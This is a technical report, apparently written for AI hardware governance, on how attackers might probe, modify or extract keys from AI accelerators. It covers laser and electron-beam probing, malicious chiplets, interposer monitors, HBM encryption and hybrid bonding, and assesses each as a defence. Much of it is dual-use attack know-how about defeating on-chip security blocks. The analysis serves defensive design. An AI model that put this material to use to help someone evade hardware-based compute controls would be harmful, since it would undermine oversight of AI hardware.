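The H100 is made on a 5-nanometre-class process and Rubin on a 3-nanometre one. These names no longer match any particular dimension on the chip, but smaller numbers still mean smaller transistors. Nobody appears to have published an attack that extracts a key through the back of a chip made at 7 nanometres or below.

One reason is that light blurs small details. The closest that two points can be while still appearing separate is about

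R = 0.61 × λ ÷ NA,

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) gives an NA of about 3 for the best lenses, which touch the silicon. At a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres, this gives

0.61 × 1,064 ÷ 3 ≈ 216 nanometres.

The densest memory cell on a 5-nanometre process covers about 0.021 square micrometres, equivalent to a square 145 nanometres on a side, so neighbouring cells would blur together in an optical reading. Registers are larger, and according to the same 2020 work, others had read memory on a 14-nanometre process, so optical reading gets harder gradually rather than becoming impossible at a particular node. Failure analysts still use lasers on chips down to about 5 nanometres, usually with design files that identify the transistor they are looking at.

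Electrons can resolve much smaller features. An electron microscope scans the surface with a narrow beam, and the number of low-energy electrons that leave each point depends partly on the voltage there. *High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing*, a 2020 paper on a tool built at Intel, describes resolving individual fins, the raised strips of silicon that form modern transistors. It also covers imaging logic states and analysing a memory array.

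Amini, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Study of E-beam and Optical Probing Approaches in Attacking the ICs*, compared the two methods on the same test circuit. At 100 kilohertz, the optical signal was already nearly lost in noise, while the electron beam worked at every frequency they tried and could also detect static signals. But they used a 180-nanometre chip, partly because it was cheap and easier to prepare. They also had to remove the silicon down to the insulating trenches between transistors, which makes heat harder to carry away, and they needed optical methods to find the right area first.

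By October 2026, researchers were using electron beams specifically to test security. *E-beam Probing for Hardware Security Assessment of Data Leakage in Microcontrollers (2026)* reports reading data from a microcontroller's flash memory as the data crossed an internal wire. The beam captured single operations without averaging, so an attacker with this equipment may not need the chip to repeat an operation. However, the test read only one of 256 parallel signals, and a microcontroller is far simpler than an accelerator.

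### Power wiring that blocks the light

Chipmakers are starting to put a die's power wiring and signal wiring on opposite sides of its transistors. This arrangement, called backside power delivery, reduces voltage losses and frees space for signals, but it leaves metal on both sides of the transistors. Intel, whose version is called PowerVia, said it had to redevelop many of its debugging techniques because they relied on direct access to the transistors. To check the new techniques, Intel's designers hid deliberate errors in a test chip, and the debugging team found them.

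Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) explains that the dense metal used for backside power delivery blocks infrared light and makes changes with a focused ion beam more difficult. From the cooler down, the usual design has a supporting layer of silicon, the signal wiring, the transistors, and then the power wiring, which faces the solder bumps. Removing the supporting silicon would therefore still leave the signal wiring covering the transistors. Heat also has to pass through this metal to reach the cooler, which leaves less of the temperature budget for a protective layer on top.

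The barrier will not help existing accelerators, because the H100, Blackwell and Rubin all use conventional power wiring. TSMC designed its A16 process, which has backside power, mainly for data-centre processors. Press reports have linked A16 to Feynman, the NVIDIA generation planned for 2028, but those plans can change.

Some researchers believe electron beams will reach circuits that light no longer can. Asadizanjani (2024), in *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)*, argues that an attacker with standard preparation tools and a suitably wired electron microscope could extract data within a few days, and that preparing the sample has little effect on the circuit. Kirby and Gu, in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, say an electron beam can reach transistors from either side, and describe removing layers precisely to reach circuits under the power wiring. Their employer, Thermo Fisher Scientific,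 sells the instruments.

Manufacturers have already used electron-beam probing on chips with backside power. *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration (EADA) for Fault Isolation in PowerVia* (Huening, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes Intel's work, and *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025) describes probing an A16 device. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes how a thermal camera helped locate a fault in a 2-nanometre chip with backside power by detecting heat from the transistors.

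These results suggest that backside power is probably not a permanent barrier. But a manufacturer has the design files, special test connections and plenty of identical samples. An outside attacker would have to find a small security block among tens of billions of transistors and uncover it without breaking the wires it needs to run. They would also have to power the accelerator in a vacuum, where no air carries heat away. An owner with thousands of accelerators could practise until this worked, but the attack would take much more skill and equipment than the laser attacks on FPGAs.

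### Defences on the die

A good backside defence has to conduct heat as well as stop an attacker. It should also work without power, since a laser can image a battery-backed key while the chip is off.

| Defence | Test result | Effect on cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Copper stripes buried in the back | Reduced the voltage disturbance from infrared light by about 65% | Small |
| Heavily doped silicon, which absorbs infrared light | Known optical effect, no attack test reported | Small |
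| Tiny silicon pyramids near the transistors | Scrambled the reflected light in simulations | Little, since they can sit below the transistors |
| Sensors that measure signal delay | Laser changed the delay by only 0.792 trillionths of a second | None |
| Guard circuit for battery-backed key memory | Prototype stopped key extraction by thermal laser stimulation | None |
| Moving circuits around the chip | Effective on FPGAs against stored-state imaging | None |

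Nagata and Miki's copper stripes protect only the circuits directly beneath them. When the researchers aimed the laser at a gap between the stripes, it disturbed the chip about as much as it did an unprotected one. They suggest placing key registers under the copper, which is sensible because registers take up little space.

Even a gap may make reading harder. In the copper mesh that Miki and colleagues built, the gaps were 10 micrometres wide and the outer edge of the copper was about 40 micrometres from the transistors. Light can then reach a point below the middle of a gap only within about 7 degrees of vertical, as measured across the gap. Silicon has a refractive index of about 3.5, so the numerical aperture in that direction falls to

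3.5 × sin 7.1° ≈ 0.43.

By the earlier formula, the finest visible detail would then be about 1.5 micrometres across, seven times coarser than with the best lens. This is only a geometric estimate, but it suggests a mesh could hide dense circuits from a laser while still letting in enough light to cause errors.

In Nagata and Miki's capacitive mesh, which has deeper stripes, the working die is only 20 micrometres thick and is bonded at the back to 375 micrometres of silicon. Together they are no thicker than many ordinary dies, so most of the added thermal resistance should come from the oxide joint between them. The thin die would probably break if someone tried to separate the two.

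Doped silicon needs no power or wiring, but an attacker can thin it until enough light gets through. The pyramids that Shen, Asadizanjani and colleagues propose in *Nanopyramid* are also passive. They scatter light so that a reading from one register includes reflections from its neighbours. The researchers simulated them on transistors for a 16-nanometre process but had not yet made a chip. Neither defence would be much use against an electron beam once the attacker has removed the silicon.

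The tiny change in the table comes from *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques (2024)*, which tested the laser at full power and judged delay sensors insufficient. The paper also found that the circuits driving the interposer's wires are easier to probe than internal circuits. A more basic problem is that delay sensors rely on switching logic, so they cannot help when the chip is off.

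The guard circuit from Lohrke and colleagues' 2018 work avoids that problem by protecting the key memory even while the FPGA is off. That memory already needs a battery, but accelerators currently keep their identity keys in fuses and have no such battery. Moving circuits around suits FPGAs because their logic is programmable, whereas a GPU's logic is fixed at the factory. A designer could still build a GPU to move a key between several sets of registers or erase it immediately after use.

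### Hardening one small block

Some engineers and AI governance researchers argue that protecting a small security block on the compute die is more practical than putting sensors around the whole package. The block would hold the keys, check licences and count computation. The outer surface of an MI300X package has about 12,500 times the area of a one-square-millimetre block.

A small block also makes cooling easier. Suppose it gives off 0.05 watts per square millimetre, compared with an average of 0.75 in the earlier Rubin example. A 50-micrometre plastic film above it would then add

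0.05 × 0.00005 ÷ (0.2 × 0.000001) ≈ 12.5 degrees,

instead of about 190. The manufacturer would have to put the film in a shallow recess, because a raised patch would hold the cooler away from the rest of the die. Copper or ceramic would still be better, but the designer would have many more materials to choose from.

The best argument for the block is that defeating it on many accelerators would take too long. If an attacker needed one day with an ion-beam instrument to change the logic on each die, modifying 100,000 accelerators would take 274 instrument-years, or about five and a half years with 50 instruments. By then, much of the hardware would be out of date. Spreading many security blocks among the ordinary circuits, as in Petrie's earlier design, could require several changes per die and take even longer.

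This argument applies to attacks that change logic, but not to attacks that steal a secret, because opening one package may be enough to steal it. The blocks should therefore hold as few secrets as possible.

An attacker might also leave the hardened block intact and cut the wires it uses to slow the chip, or feed its meter false signals. To prevent this, the designer would have to build those connections into circuits that the accelerator needs for useful work. Even then, the block would not protect the weights in HBM.

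Hardening a block is probably the more practical way to stop an owner from modifying accelerators in bulk, because each chip adds to the attacker's work even if no sensor detects the attack. It is much less convincing against a well-equipped attacker who needs only one key. Against that attacker, the manufacturer would want both a shield over the block and a package that reacts before anyone can reach it. AMD's advice to use an enclosure suggests that chipmakers do not expect the silicon to be enough on its own.

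## Links between chiplets and memory inside the package

Even a well-protected compute die must exchange data with the other dies in its package. On a single die, a signal travels through tiny transistors and fine wires under many layers of metal. When designers split the die in two, the same signal passes through a large transistor called a driver, a solder bump, a wire in the interposer, a second bump and a receiver. These parts are all bigger than the ones they replace, and an attacker can guess roughly where they are.

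### Wires, pitch and bandwidth

The best-documented die-to-die link is Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open standard from a consortium of more than 140 companies. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) gives figures for its 2.5D version, whose wires are less than 2 millimetres long. *IP sub-system takes chiplet memory bandwidth to 1.2 TBps* (Elliott, 2024) describes an interface for HBM3E, the type of memory in Blackwell, and *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* (Tom's Hardware) gives its bandwidth per millimetre of die edge.

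| | One UCIe link | One HBM3E stack |
|---|---|---|
| Data wires | 64 in each direction | 1,024, shared by reads and writes |
| Distance between bumps | 25 to 55 micrometres | Tens of micrometres |
| Fastest rate per wire | 64 gigabits per second | 9.2 gigabits per second |
| Bandwidth | 512 gigabytes per second in each direction | 1.2 terabytes per second |
| Bandwidth per millimetre of die edge | 2.6 terabytes per second, both directions together | 0.6 terabytes per second |

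An attacker has to read about a thousand wires to capture all the traffic between a GPU and one memory stack, but may need only a few to get a key if the key ever crosses a link in readable form.

### Reading the drivers with a laser

The AMD/Xilinx VU9P is an FPGA with three identical 16-nanometre dies on a silicon interposer, and 17,280 wires join each die to its neighbour. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* compared ordinary registers inside this chip's dies with the drivers of the interposer wires as targets for a laser microscope. A driver has to charge a bump and a wire that may be several millimetres long, so designers give it much larger transistors.

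Under the microscope, drivers showed up as large separate spots, while pairs of ordinary registers blurred together. The drivers also gave cleaner signals than the registers after the same number of repetitions. The researchers needed a couple of hours to find the first drivers on an unfamiliar chip, but could then recognise a column of them by sight within minutes. They could not do this with the internal circuits.

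Smaller transistors make laser probing harder, but a driver's size depends on the wire it has to charge as well as on the manufacturing process. The drivers in a 3-nanometre accelerator may therefore still be large enough to probe. However, the short links in newer packages need less powerful drivers than the VU9P's, and nobody appears to have tested this possibility.

The researchers also tested whether the chip could detect the laser. Light at the wavelength they used, 1.3 micrometres, can only warm the silicon, which slows the signal slightly. To cancel out the effect of ordinary temperature changes, they compared the delay of the probed wire with that of a distant one. At full laser power, the difference between the two delays shifted by 0.792 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The sensor adjusted its clock in steps 18 times as large, so it could resolve the shift only by combining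 many readings.

The shift also built up over about a second, much as it would if nearby circuits had become more active. It was proportional to the laser's power, so an attacker could reduce it by using a weaker beam.

As a partial defence, the researchers propose that the sending die combine its data with a fresh stream of random bits and send that stream to the other die over a few monitored wires. The random bits make every repetition different, so averaging the readings no longer helps an attacker. The researchers do not consider this secure encryption, because all the data wires share one random stream. An attacker who could read two data wires at the same instant could combine the readings and cancel the random bits.

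For an accelerator, this defence would matter most on the wires to memory. A GPU that generates text repeatedly reads the same weights, which gives an attacker the repetition that laser probing needs. Copying a whole model this way would still be very slow, because the attacker would have to record thousands of wires, each switching up to 46 times as fast as the study's 100-megahertz test signals. A key is much smaller than a model, so it would be easier to copy. Designers should keep keys on the die that uses them, or encrypt them before they cross a link.

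### Using one chiplet to observe another

An attacker who controls one die in the package might be able to spy on another without a microscope. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) consider a package that includes a communication chiplet with an antenna or another contactless interface. If the chiplet's supplier is dishonest, or someone has altered its firmware, an attacker could use the antenna to pick up electromagnetic signals from the die next to it.

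Their target was a small circuit that combines an 8-bit input x with an 8-bit key k and looks up the result in the S-box, a fixed table in the AES cipher. The current that such a circuit draws depends partly on how many of its output bits are 1. For every possible key, the attacker therefore predicts

L = number of 1s in S(x ⊕ k)

for each input, then checks which key's predictions best match the recorded signal.

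The researchers simulated the circuit's current for all 256 inputs and fed it into a model of a power wire with a second chiplet 20 micrometres away. They tried two sensors on the second chiplet, a metal plate 50 micrometres square and a line 1 millimetre long. The correct key stood out with both sensors. The plate distorted the signal, so they had to reconstruct it first. With the line, only the last part of each recording was useful.

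The assessment is entirely simulated, though the paper's abstract calls it experimental, and the conditions favour the attacker. The target is a toy circuit from a 130-nanometre process, with no other activity around it. The model leaves out the capacitors that normally steady a chip's supply voltage. The second chiplet faces the first from above, whereas the compute dies in an accelerator usually sit side by side. Di Natale and colleagues conclude only that some leakage is possible and advise caution about its strength.

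The shared power supply is a more realistic route on an accelerator, which has no obvious need for an antenna. Di Natale and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one chip sensed the activity of another on the same board, and ChipletQuake's sensors could distinguish circuits on a neighbouring die. A malicious die could contain similar sensors built from ordinary logic. Sensors in the lid would not detect this attack, because it does not involve opening the package.

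### Malicious and substituted chiplets

A malicious die could also send false messages. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) lists ways such a die could read, alter or divert traffic between other chiplets, or impersonate one of them. In one example, the die exploits cache coherence, the protocol that keeps different dies' copies of the same data consistent. It claims exclusive ownership of a memory address, collects the other dies' acknowledgements and then overwrites the data. The operating system's permissions do not stop this attack because the protocol works below them.

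This is mostly a concern about future supply chains. Williams and colleagues note that in nearly all current 2.5D products, one company designs the chiplets and another manufactures them. Accelerators are a partial exception because their memory stacks come from separate companies. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious chiplet might reconstruct a model's design or steal its weights, because language models move data between chiplets in very predictable patterns. The paper describes this as a security gap that researchers have not yet addressed.

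An owner would instead want to replace a die that enforces a rule with one that does not. The owner would have to detach the old die from its underfill and attach a new one with a matching bump pattern, without damaging its neighbours. Memory is probably the easiest part to substitute in principle, because several companies make stacks to the same standard.

### Chiplet authentication and UCIe

Authentication lets one trusted die check the others. A typical exchange goes as follows:

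1. During manufacture, the chiplet receives a secret key that the trusted die also has or can derive.
2. At startup, the trusted die sends the chiplet a fresh random number.
3. The chiplet uses its key to compute a short code from the random number and a description of its own state, such as whether its debug port is open.
4. The trusted die computes the same code and compares the two. If they differ, it can refuse to start the package.

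A substituted chiplet without the key fails this check, and the random number rules out old answers, as it does in GPU attestation.

UCIe has only recently gained the necessary features. *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (Das Sharma) describes an optional management network that links all the chiplets in a package, with one "management director" as its root of trust (the component whose integrity the others depend on). Engineers cannot connect test equipment to wires inside a package, so the network also lets them reach each chiplet's test and debug functions through the package's external pins. An attacker might use the same access to reach dies that have no pins of their own.

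According to the UCIe Consortium's *Specifications*, an engineering change notice then added three features. The first gives each chiplet a trust agent, a hardened block that shares derived keys with a central security director. The second reports the chiplet's life-cycle stage, from manufacturing to disposal, and controls access to its debug functions. The third, Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State, lets the director verify that report cryptographically at startup and during operation. One of the defined stages is failure analysis, when a manufacturer wants debug access that an owner should not have. A governance scheme would have to prevent an owner from moving a working chip into that stage.

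The UCIe Consortium released UCIe 4.0 in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*. It includes the trusted reporting and protects management messages against alteration. The consortium's summary lists no encryption for the much faster data wires. If an attacker left every genuine chiplet in place and read the wires between them, the package would therefore still pass all the checks. A chiplet whose manufacturer built in a flaw would also pass, because it has a valid key.

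UCIe could also help with tamper response. Version 3.0 added a shared wire that can send an emergency signal to every chiplet at once, and priority messages that take at most 60 nanoseconds. Das Sharma describes both mainly as ways to handle overheating and power events, but the shared wire also accepts signals that the manufacturer defines. A sensor on one chiplet could use this wire to trigger key erasure on all the others.

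None of this applies automatically to an accelerator that uses its manufacturer's own links. Ordinary HBM stacks do not use UCIe either. However, version 4.0 adds a standard connection to memory, so future stacks could contain trust agents.

### The interposer as root of trust

Williams and colleagues object to putting the root of trust in a chiplet, because the chiplet's manufacturer might be dishonest and the chiplet can only inspect the traffic it receives. They would put the root of trust in an active interposer, which contains logic as well as wires. Every message between chiplets has to cross the interposer, so a chiplet cannot avoid the interposer's checks or send messages under another chiplet's identity.

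Some monitors in the interposer compare each request with a list of permissions and block any that the list does not allow. Others check coherence messages and hide traffic from chiplets that are not authorized to access it. In a 64-core processor design, checking coherence messages reduced performance by about 4% on average. Logic occupies only 2.68% of the interposer's area.

The design assumes that the interposer is trustworthy. Williams and colleagues consider this realistic because an interposer can be made with an old process, such as 65 nanometres, that factories in many countries can run. That would suit a government protecting its own computers, but two rival states would have to agree on a factory or inspect finished interposers closely enough to satisfy both. The large features of an old process would make inspection easier but would also make the circuits easier to probe.

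Nor has anyone shown that the approach works at an accelerator's speed. If Rubin fetched its data in 64-byte pieces, 22 terabytes per second would mean

22 × 10¹² ÷ 64 ≈ 344 billion requests per second.

If the interposer logic ran at 1 gigahertz, each of 344 monitors could check one request per cycle, which seems manageable. It would be much harder to receive and resend the data itself with 65-nanometre transistors, at around 10 gigabits per second per wire. Rubin apparently has a bridge-type interposer, in which the monitors would also have to fit into the small silicon bridges.

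The monitors control which die may read which data, but they do not encrypt it, so someone with a probe on an interposer wire could still read the weights.

### The cost of encrypting HBM

Encrypting data on the compute die would protect both the interposer wires and the memory stacks, because they would carry and store only encrypted data. Current accelerators very probably don't do this. Nobody appears to have published the overhead of encryption at terabytes per second, but it can be roughly estimated.

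**Engines and area.** AES encrypts blocks of 16 bytes. An engine that completes one block per cycle at 2 gigahertz handles 32 gigabytes per second, so Rubin would need

22,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 688 engines,

or 86 for each memory stack. If each engine used a million transistors, all of them together would account for about 0.2% of Rubin's 336 billion.

That leaves out buffers, wiring and control circuits. An error-correction controller provides a more cautious comparison, since it also has to process every byte moving to or from memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Reliability Extension Architecture for Cost-Effective HBM* describes one that occupies 15.2 square millimetres and uses 17.5 watts at 3.56 terabytes per second, in a model of a 7-nanometre process. Scaled up to 22 terabytes per second, it would take about 94 square millimetres, or about 6% of the area of Rubin's two compute dies, and about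 108 watts, or about 5% of Rubin's higher power setting. Encryption should need less area and power on Rubin's newer process, but the comparison shows that the amounts may not be negligible.

**Latency.** AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds. At one round per cycle, an engine takes 7 nanoseconds, while a GPU typically waits several hundred nanoseconds for data from HBM. A common method hides most of even this delay:

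encrypted data = data ⊕ AES(key, address, version).

The version number changes whenever the data does, which prevents the repetitions that WireTap exploited in server memory. The engine can compute the AES part without the data, so it can start while the memory is still responding. One version number could cover a whole set of weights, because the GPU loads them once and then only reads them. Partial results change constantly, so they would need many more.

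**Integrity tags.** To detect altered data, the GPU also has to store a tag with each block and check it on every read. Tags take up both memory and bandwidth, as these figures for 8-byte tags on Rubin show:

| Data covered by each tag | Memory left for data | Bandwidth left for data |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |
| 64 bytes | 256 GB | 19.6 TB/s |
| 512 bytes | 284 GB | 21.7 TB/s |

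Large blocks suit weights, which a GPU reads in long sequences. They are wasteful for small scattered reads, because the GPU has to fetch the whole block to check its tag. If an attacker replaces a block with an older version and its matching tag, the check will still pass unless the tag covers a version number that the GPU stores securely.

Encryption without tags therefore looks practical, and delay is probably less of an obstacle than Jain and colleagues think. This encryption would stop an attacker from reading weights off the interposer, which seems much easier than changing data on a thousand fast wires while the GPU is running. Designers could then reserve tags for the small part of memory that contains instructions or security settings.

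### A guarantee chiplet under the memory

*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a trusted die on the path between the processor and its memory. An open-source "guarantee chiplet" would sit beneath each stack of HBM and observe the traffic. It could sign statements about what was in memory or which instructions the GPU had fetched. It could also check randomly chosen parts of a claimed computation.

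Random checks work well against large-scale cheating. If a fraction f of the computation differs from what the owner claims, the chance that n independent checks find at least one difference is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For a false claim about 1% of the work, 500 checks succeed with a probability of about 99.3%.

Petrie lists several advantages. One design could work with many companies' accelerators because they use the same HBM standard. The chiplet also does not require trusting the main compute die, which would help if two states did not trust the same chipmaker. But it can observe only data that reaches memory. A GPU keeps some intermediate results in its own caches, and it usually spreads data across all its stacks, so the chiplets would have to combine their observations.

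The proposal also conflicts with encrypting HBM on the compute die, because the chiplet would then see only encrypted data. Either the GPU would have to share the key with the chiplet, which gives an attacker a second place to look for it, or the chiplet would have to do the encryption itself, which leaves the wires between the chiplet and the GPU unprotected.

Industry trends are partly favourable. Every stack already has a base die, and although Petrie and Aarne note that HBM has little programmable logic today, more functions are moving to the base die. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026), for example, considers splitting the memory controller between the processor and the base die. But Marvell is developing custom HBM with its own interface, four times as dense as the standard one. If other companies do the same, a single guarantee chiplet will no longer fit every accelerator.

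Petrie also says that the chiplet's position makes it inherently tamper-resistant. The reasoning is plausible. Memory dies cover the chiplet from above and the interposer covers it from below, so a laser microscope has no clear view of its transistors. An attacker who grinds down from the top would have to go through as many as a dozen memory dies and the metal in each. But Petrie's abstract reports no test of the claim, and several experiments could challenge it:

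- **Removing the memory dies.** Engineers could take the dies off a sample stack one by one and check whether the chiplet underneath still works. If it does, they could then try to image its registers. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes structural and materials analyses of an HBM3E package from a current server, so commercial laboratories already take an interest in such stacks, but these analyses do not require the stack to keep working.
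- **Detaching the whole stack.** This would expose the underside of the chiplet. A useful test would measure how often stacks survive removal, and whether the chiplet still signs statements when it receives power outside the package.
- **Working from the side.** Biswas and colleagues exposed the interposer between a GPU and its memory without reporting damage. A test could check whether an attacker can reach the chiplet's wires there and feed it false traffic.
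- **Replacing the stack.** Engineers could fit ordinary HBM in place of a stack with a guarantee chiplet and see whether the accelerator runs.

The last experiment would test whether the proposal depends on the compute die. If the compute die accepts any memory, an owner who succeeds in making the replacement has a working accelerator without a guarantee chiplet. An inspector would notice the change because the accelerator's signatures would be missing, so the scheme could still verify what declared accelerators did. But preventing the owner from using the accelerator at all would require the compute die to refuse memory that fails authentication, which would make the scheme depend on the compute die.

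## Hybrid bonding and 3D stacking as a barrier to probing

Petrie's argument that memory dies would protect a guarantee chiplet beneath them also applies to other stacks. When one die sits on top of another, an attacker has to get through or around the upper die to reach the lower one. How hard this is depends partly on how the dies are joined. Solder bumps leave a gap for underfill, which an attacker may be able to remove, while hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper and leaves no gap.

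### From solder to fused copper

Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, describe the process, which has five main steps:

1. The factory covers the surface of each die with an insulator, usually silicon oxide, and sets copper pads into it.
2. It polishes both surfaces until their roughness is below one nanometre. The copper ends up slightly lower than the insulator, by less than 2.5 nanometres according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*.
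3. It cleans the surfaces and treats them with plasma, which helps the insulators stick.
4. A machine aligns the dies and brings them together. The insulators stick immediately, though only weakly.
5. Heating strengthens this bond and makes the copper expand until the pads touch and join. *A Review of the Recent Developments in the Fabrication Processes* (2023), which covers smartphone image sensors, gives a temperature of 150 to 300°C.

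The contacts can be much closer together than solder bumps, which would merge if they were too close. If they form a square grid, their density is

contacts per square millimetre = (1,000 ÷ pitch in micrometres)²,

where the pitch is the distance from the centre of one contact to the next.

| Joint | Pitch | Contacts per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing solder microbumps | 40 µm | 625 |
| Microbumps in SK hynix's current HBM | 30 µm | about 1,100 |
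| Hybrid bonding, coarse | 10 µm | 10,000 |
| Hybrid bonding, finest example from Woychik and colleagues | 1.6 µm | about 390,000 |

### Which accelerators and memory use it

AMD has stacked compute dies on base dies since the MI300 generation, which had four base dies according to TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*. NVIDIA's current accelerators stack only their memory.

| Product | Stacked dies | Joint within the stack | Status in late 2026 |
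|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin | Memory only | Solder | In production |
| AMD MI355X | 8 compute dies on 2 base dies | Hybrid bonding | On sale |
| AMD MI455X | 8 compute dies on 2 base dies | Hybrid bonding | Introduced in 2026 |
| NVIDIA Feynman | Reportedly compute chiplets | Unconfirmed | Planned for 2028 |
| HBM4 | Up to 16 memory dies on a base die | Solder | 12-high in mass production |
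| HBM5 | Memory dies on a base die | Hybrid bonding expected | In development |

The MI455X figures come from *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* (Tom's Hardware) and *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). The report about Feynman is less certain and comes from *Nvidia durmuyor*, a Turkish news article from DonanımHaber.

Memory makers keep postponing hybrid bonding. Samsung committed in 2025 to using it for HBM4, but the industry standard then allowed stacks to be 775 micrometres high instead of 720, which left enough room for solder. In August 2026, SK hynix said it did not expect to use hybrid bonding before HBM5, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*. Chiang (2026) reports in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* that cost and process control could delay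 it further. TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026) relays Korean industry reports that Samsung may not reach volume production until 2029 or 2030.

A governance scheme that starts in the next few years should therefore expect soldered memory, even in accelerators with hybrid-bonded compute dies.

### Does a stack keep an attacker out?

*Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (2020) suggests that a stack can act as a physical enclosure and hinder probing. The argument is that the joint between the dies has no gap for a probe to enter, separating the dies destroys the contacts, and the upper die hides the lower one.

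It is largely true that a hybrid-bonded joint has no gap. The oxygen plasma that Biswas and colleagues used on the P100 removes organic materials such as mould compound and underfill, but it would not open a hybrid bond, which contains only copper and inorganic insulators. The plasma could not expose even the P100's solder bumps, which would have required an ion beam to cut through the surrounding material.

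An attacker could still attack the stack from its edges. Woychik and colleagues describe the edges as especially prone to incomplete bonding, so designers should keep sensitive contacts away from them. Hybrid bonding protects only the joints inside a stack. On AMD's accelerators, the wires between the base dies and the HBM run outside the bonded compute stack, where an attacker might reach them.

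A technician can melt solder to lift off a die, but the copper joints in a hybrid bond melt at 1,085°C, and the heat would destroy the chip long before they came apart. Prying the dies apart would probably tear the copper and the insulator. To rebond them, an attacker would need clean surfaces with less than a nanometre of roughness and a machine that aligns the dies to within about 200 nanometres. Opening and reclosing a stack without leaving a trace therefore looks extremely difficult.

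Manufacturers have a commercial reason to make hybrid bonds easier to undo, because one bad die can ruin an expensive stack. Adeia, a company that develops bonding technology, presented a "reworkable" process at a 2026 conference. Rework should be easiest before the final heating, when the bond is still weak. If it became possible on finished stacks, the argument that hybrid bonding is a barrier to probing would be much weaker.

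An attacker may not need to separate the dies. They could grind away the upper die and keep the lower one, which gets its power from below. The manufacturer has already thinned the lower die, and grinding would expose its back, making it convenient to examine with a laser microscope. The lower die should therefore be designed not to use its key when the upper die is missing, but that would not stop an attacker from reading a key stored in fuses. Splitting the key between the dies would help less than it seems to, since the attacker could read the upper die's half before grinding that die away.

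The upper die's metal wiring is the main obstacle to seeing the lower die. In the usual arrangement, an attacker looking down from the cooler sees the upper die's transistors first, then its many layers of wiring, then the lower die. Silicon itself blocks little infrared light, and thin silicon blocks even less. Woychik and colleagues show a stack of eight wafers, each only 14 micrometres thick, and silicon that thin also lets through some red light, which gives a sharper image than infrared. A security block should therefore sit under dense wiring in the upper die, and never under a gap between two compute dies.

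Stacking does not protect the top die, whose back faces the cooler just as it does on an accelerator without stacking. The top of a memory stack also faces the cooler. Jaesik Lee of SK hynix said that manufacturers grind both the logic dies and the memory stacks down to bare silicon before attaching the cold plate. Stacking can protect keys and counters only if the designer moves them to a lower die, and even there, the power and signals for the whole stack pass through contacts on the underside.

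### Spying from inside the stack

Stacking has mixed effects on attacks that measure power use or heat. An attacker outside the package sees the combined power noise of several dies, which makes it harder to isolate the signal from the die that holds the key. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an architecture that deliberately uses stacking to hide such signals.

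Stacking hinders probing from outside, but it could help a malicious die inside the stack. Halder and Ray, in *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs*, warn that such a die could monitor the heat from a neighbouring layer, and that shared power wiring makes power analysis more feasible. The simulation by Di Natale and colleagues also applies more directly to a stack than to dies placed side by side. A security die therefore needs neighbours that its designer trusts, or circuits that resist power analysis on their own.

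### X-rays, sound and cross-sections

Manufacturers have to find faults in buried joints, so they keep improving inspection methods that an attacker could also use. Current methods generally can't show the joints in fine detail without disabling the chip.

| Method | Finest detail | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial laboratory X-ray tools | 300 to 1,000 nm | Can leave it whole |
| X-ray imaging based on an electron microscope | 100 to 150 nm | Preparation is destructive |
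| X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator | 14.6 to 18.9 nm | Imaging itself does not cut it |
| Ion beam with an electron microscope | Finest available in-house | Destroys the region it examines |

The laboratory figures come from *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes a tabletop instrument and calls its method non-destructive because researchers can repeat the measurement. The chip stops working during preparation, however, so an attacker could not use the method to watch a running accelerator.

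The synchrotron results are for integrated circuits, not hybrid-bonded stacks. *An Ultra-Compact X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020) cites the 14.6-nanometre result, and *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites the 18.9-nanometre one, which used chips from a 16-nanometre process. The second method scans several hundred positions from each of a few thousand angles, so one image can take around a million exposures. The 2023 work used machine learning to make this up to 9.57 times as fast.

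A whole accelerator die would still be a huge job. If the wiring on one of Rubin's compute dies is 10 micrometres thick, the number of points in an image with 19-nanometre detail would be

800 mm² × 10 µm ÷ (19 nm)³ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵.

An attacker would more likely find the security block with a coarse scan and then image only that area.

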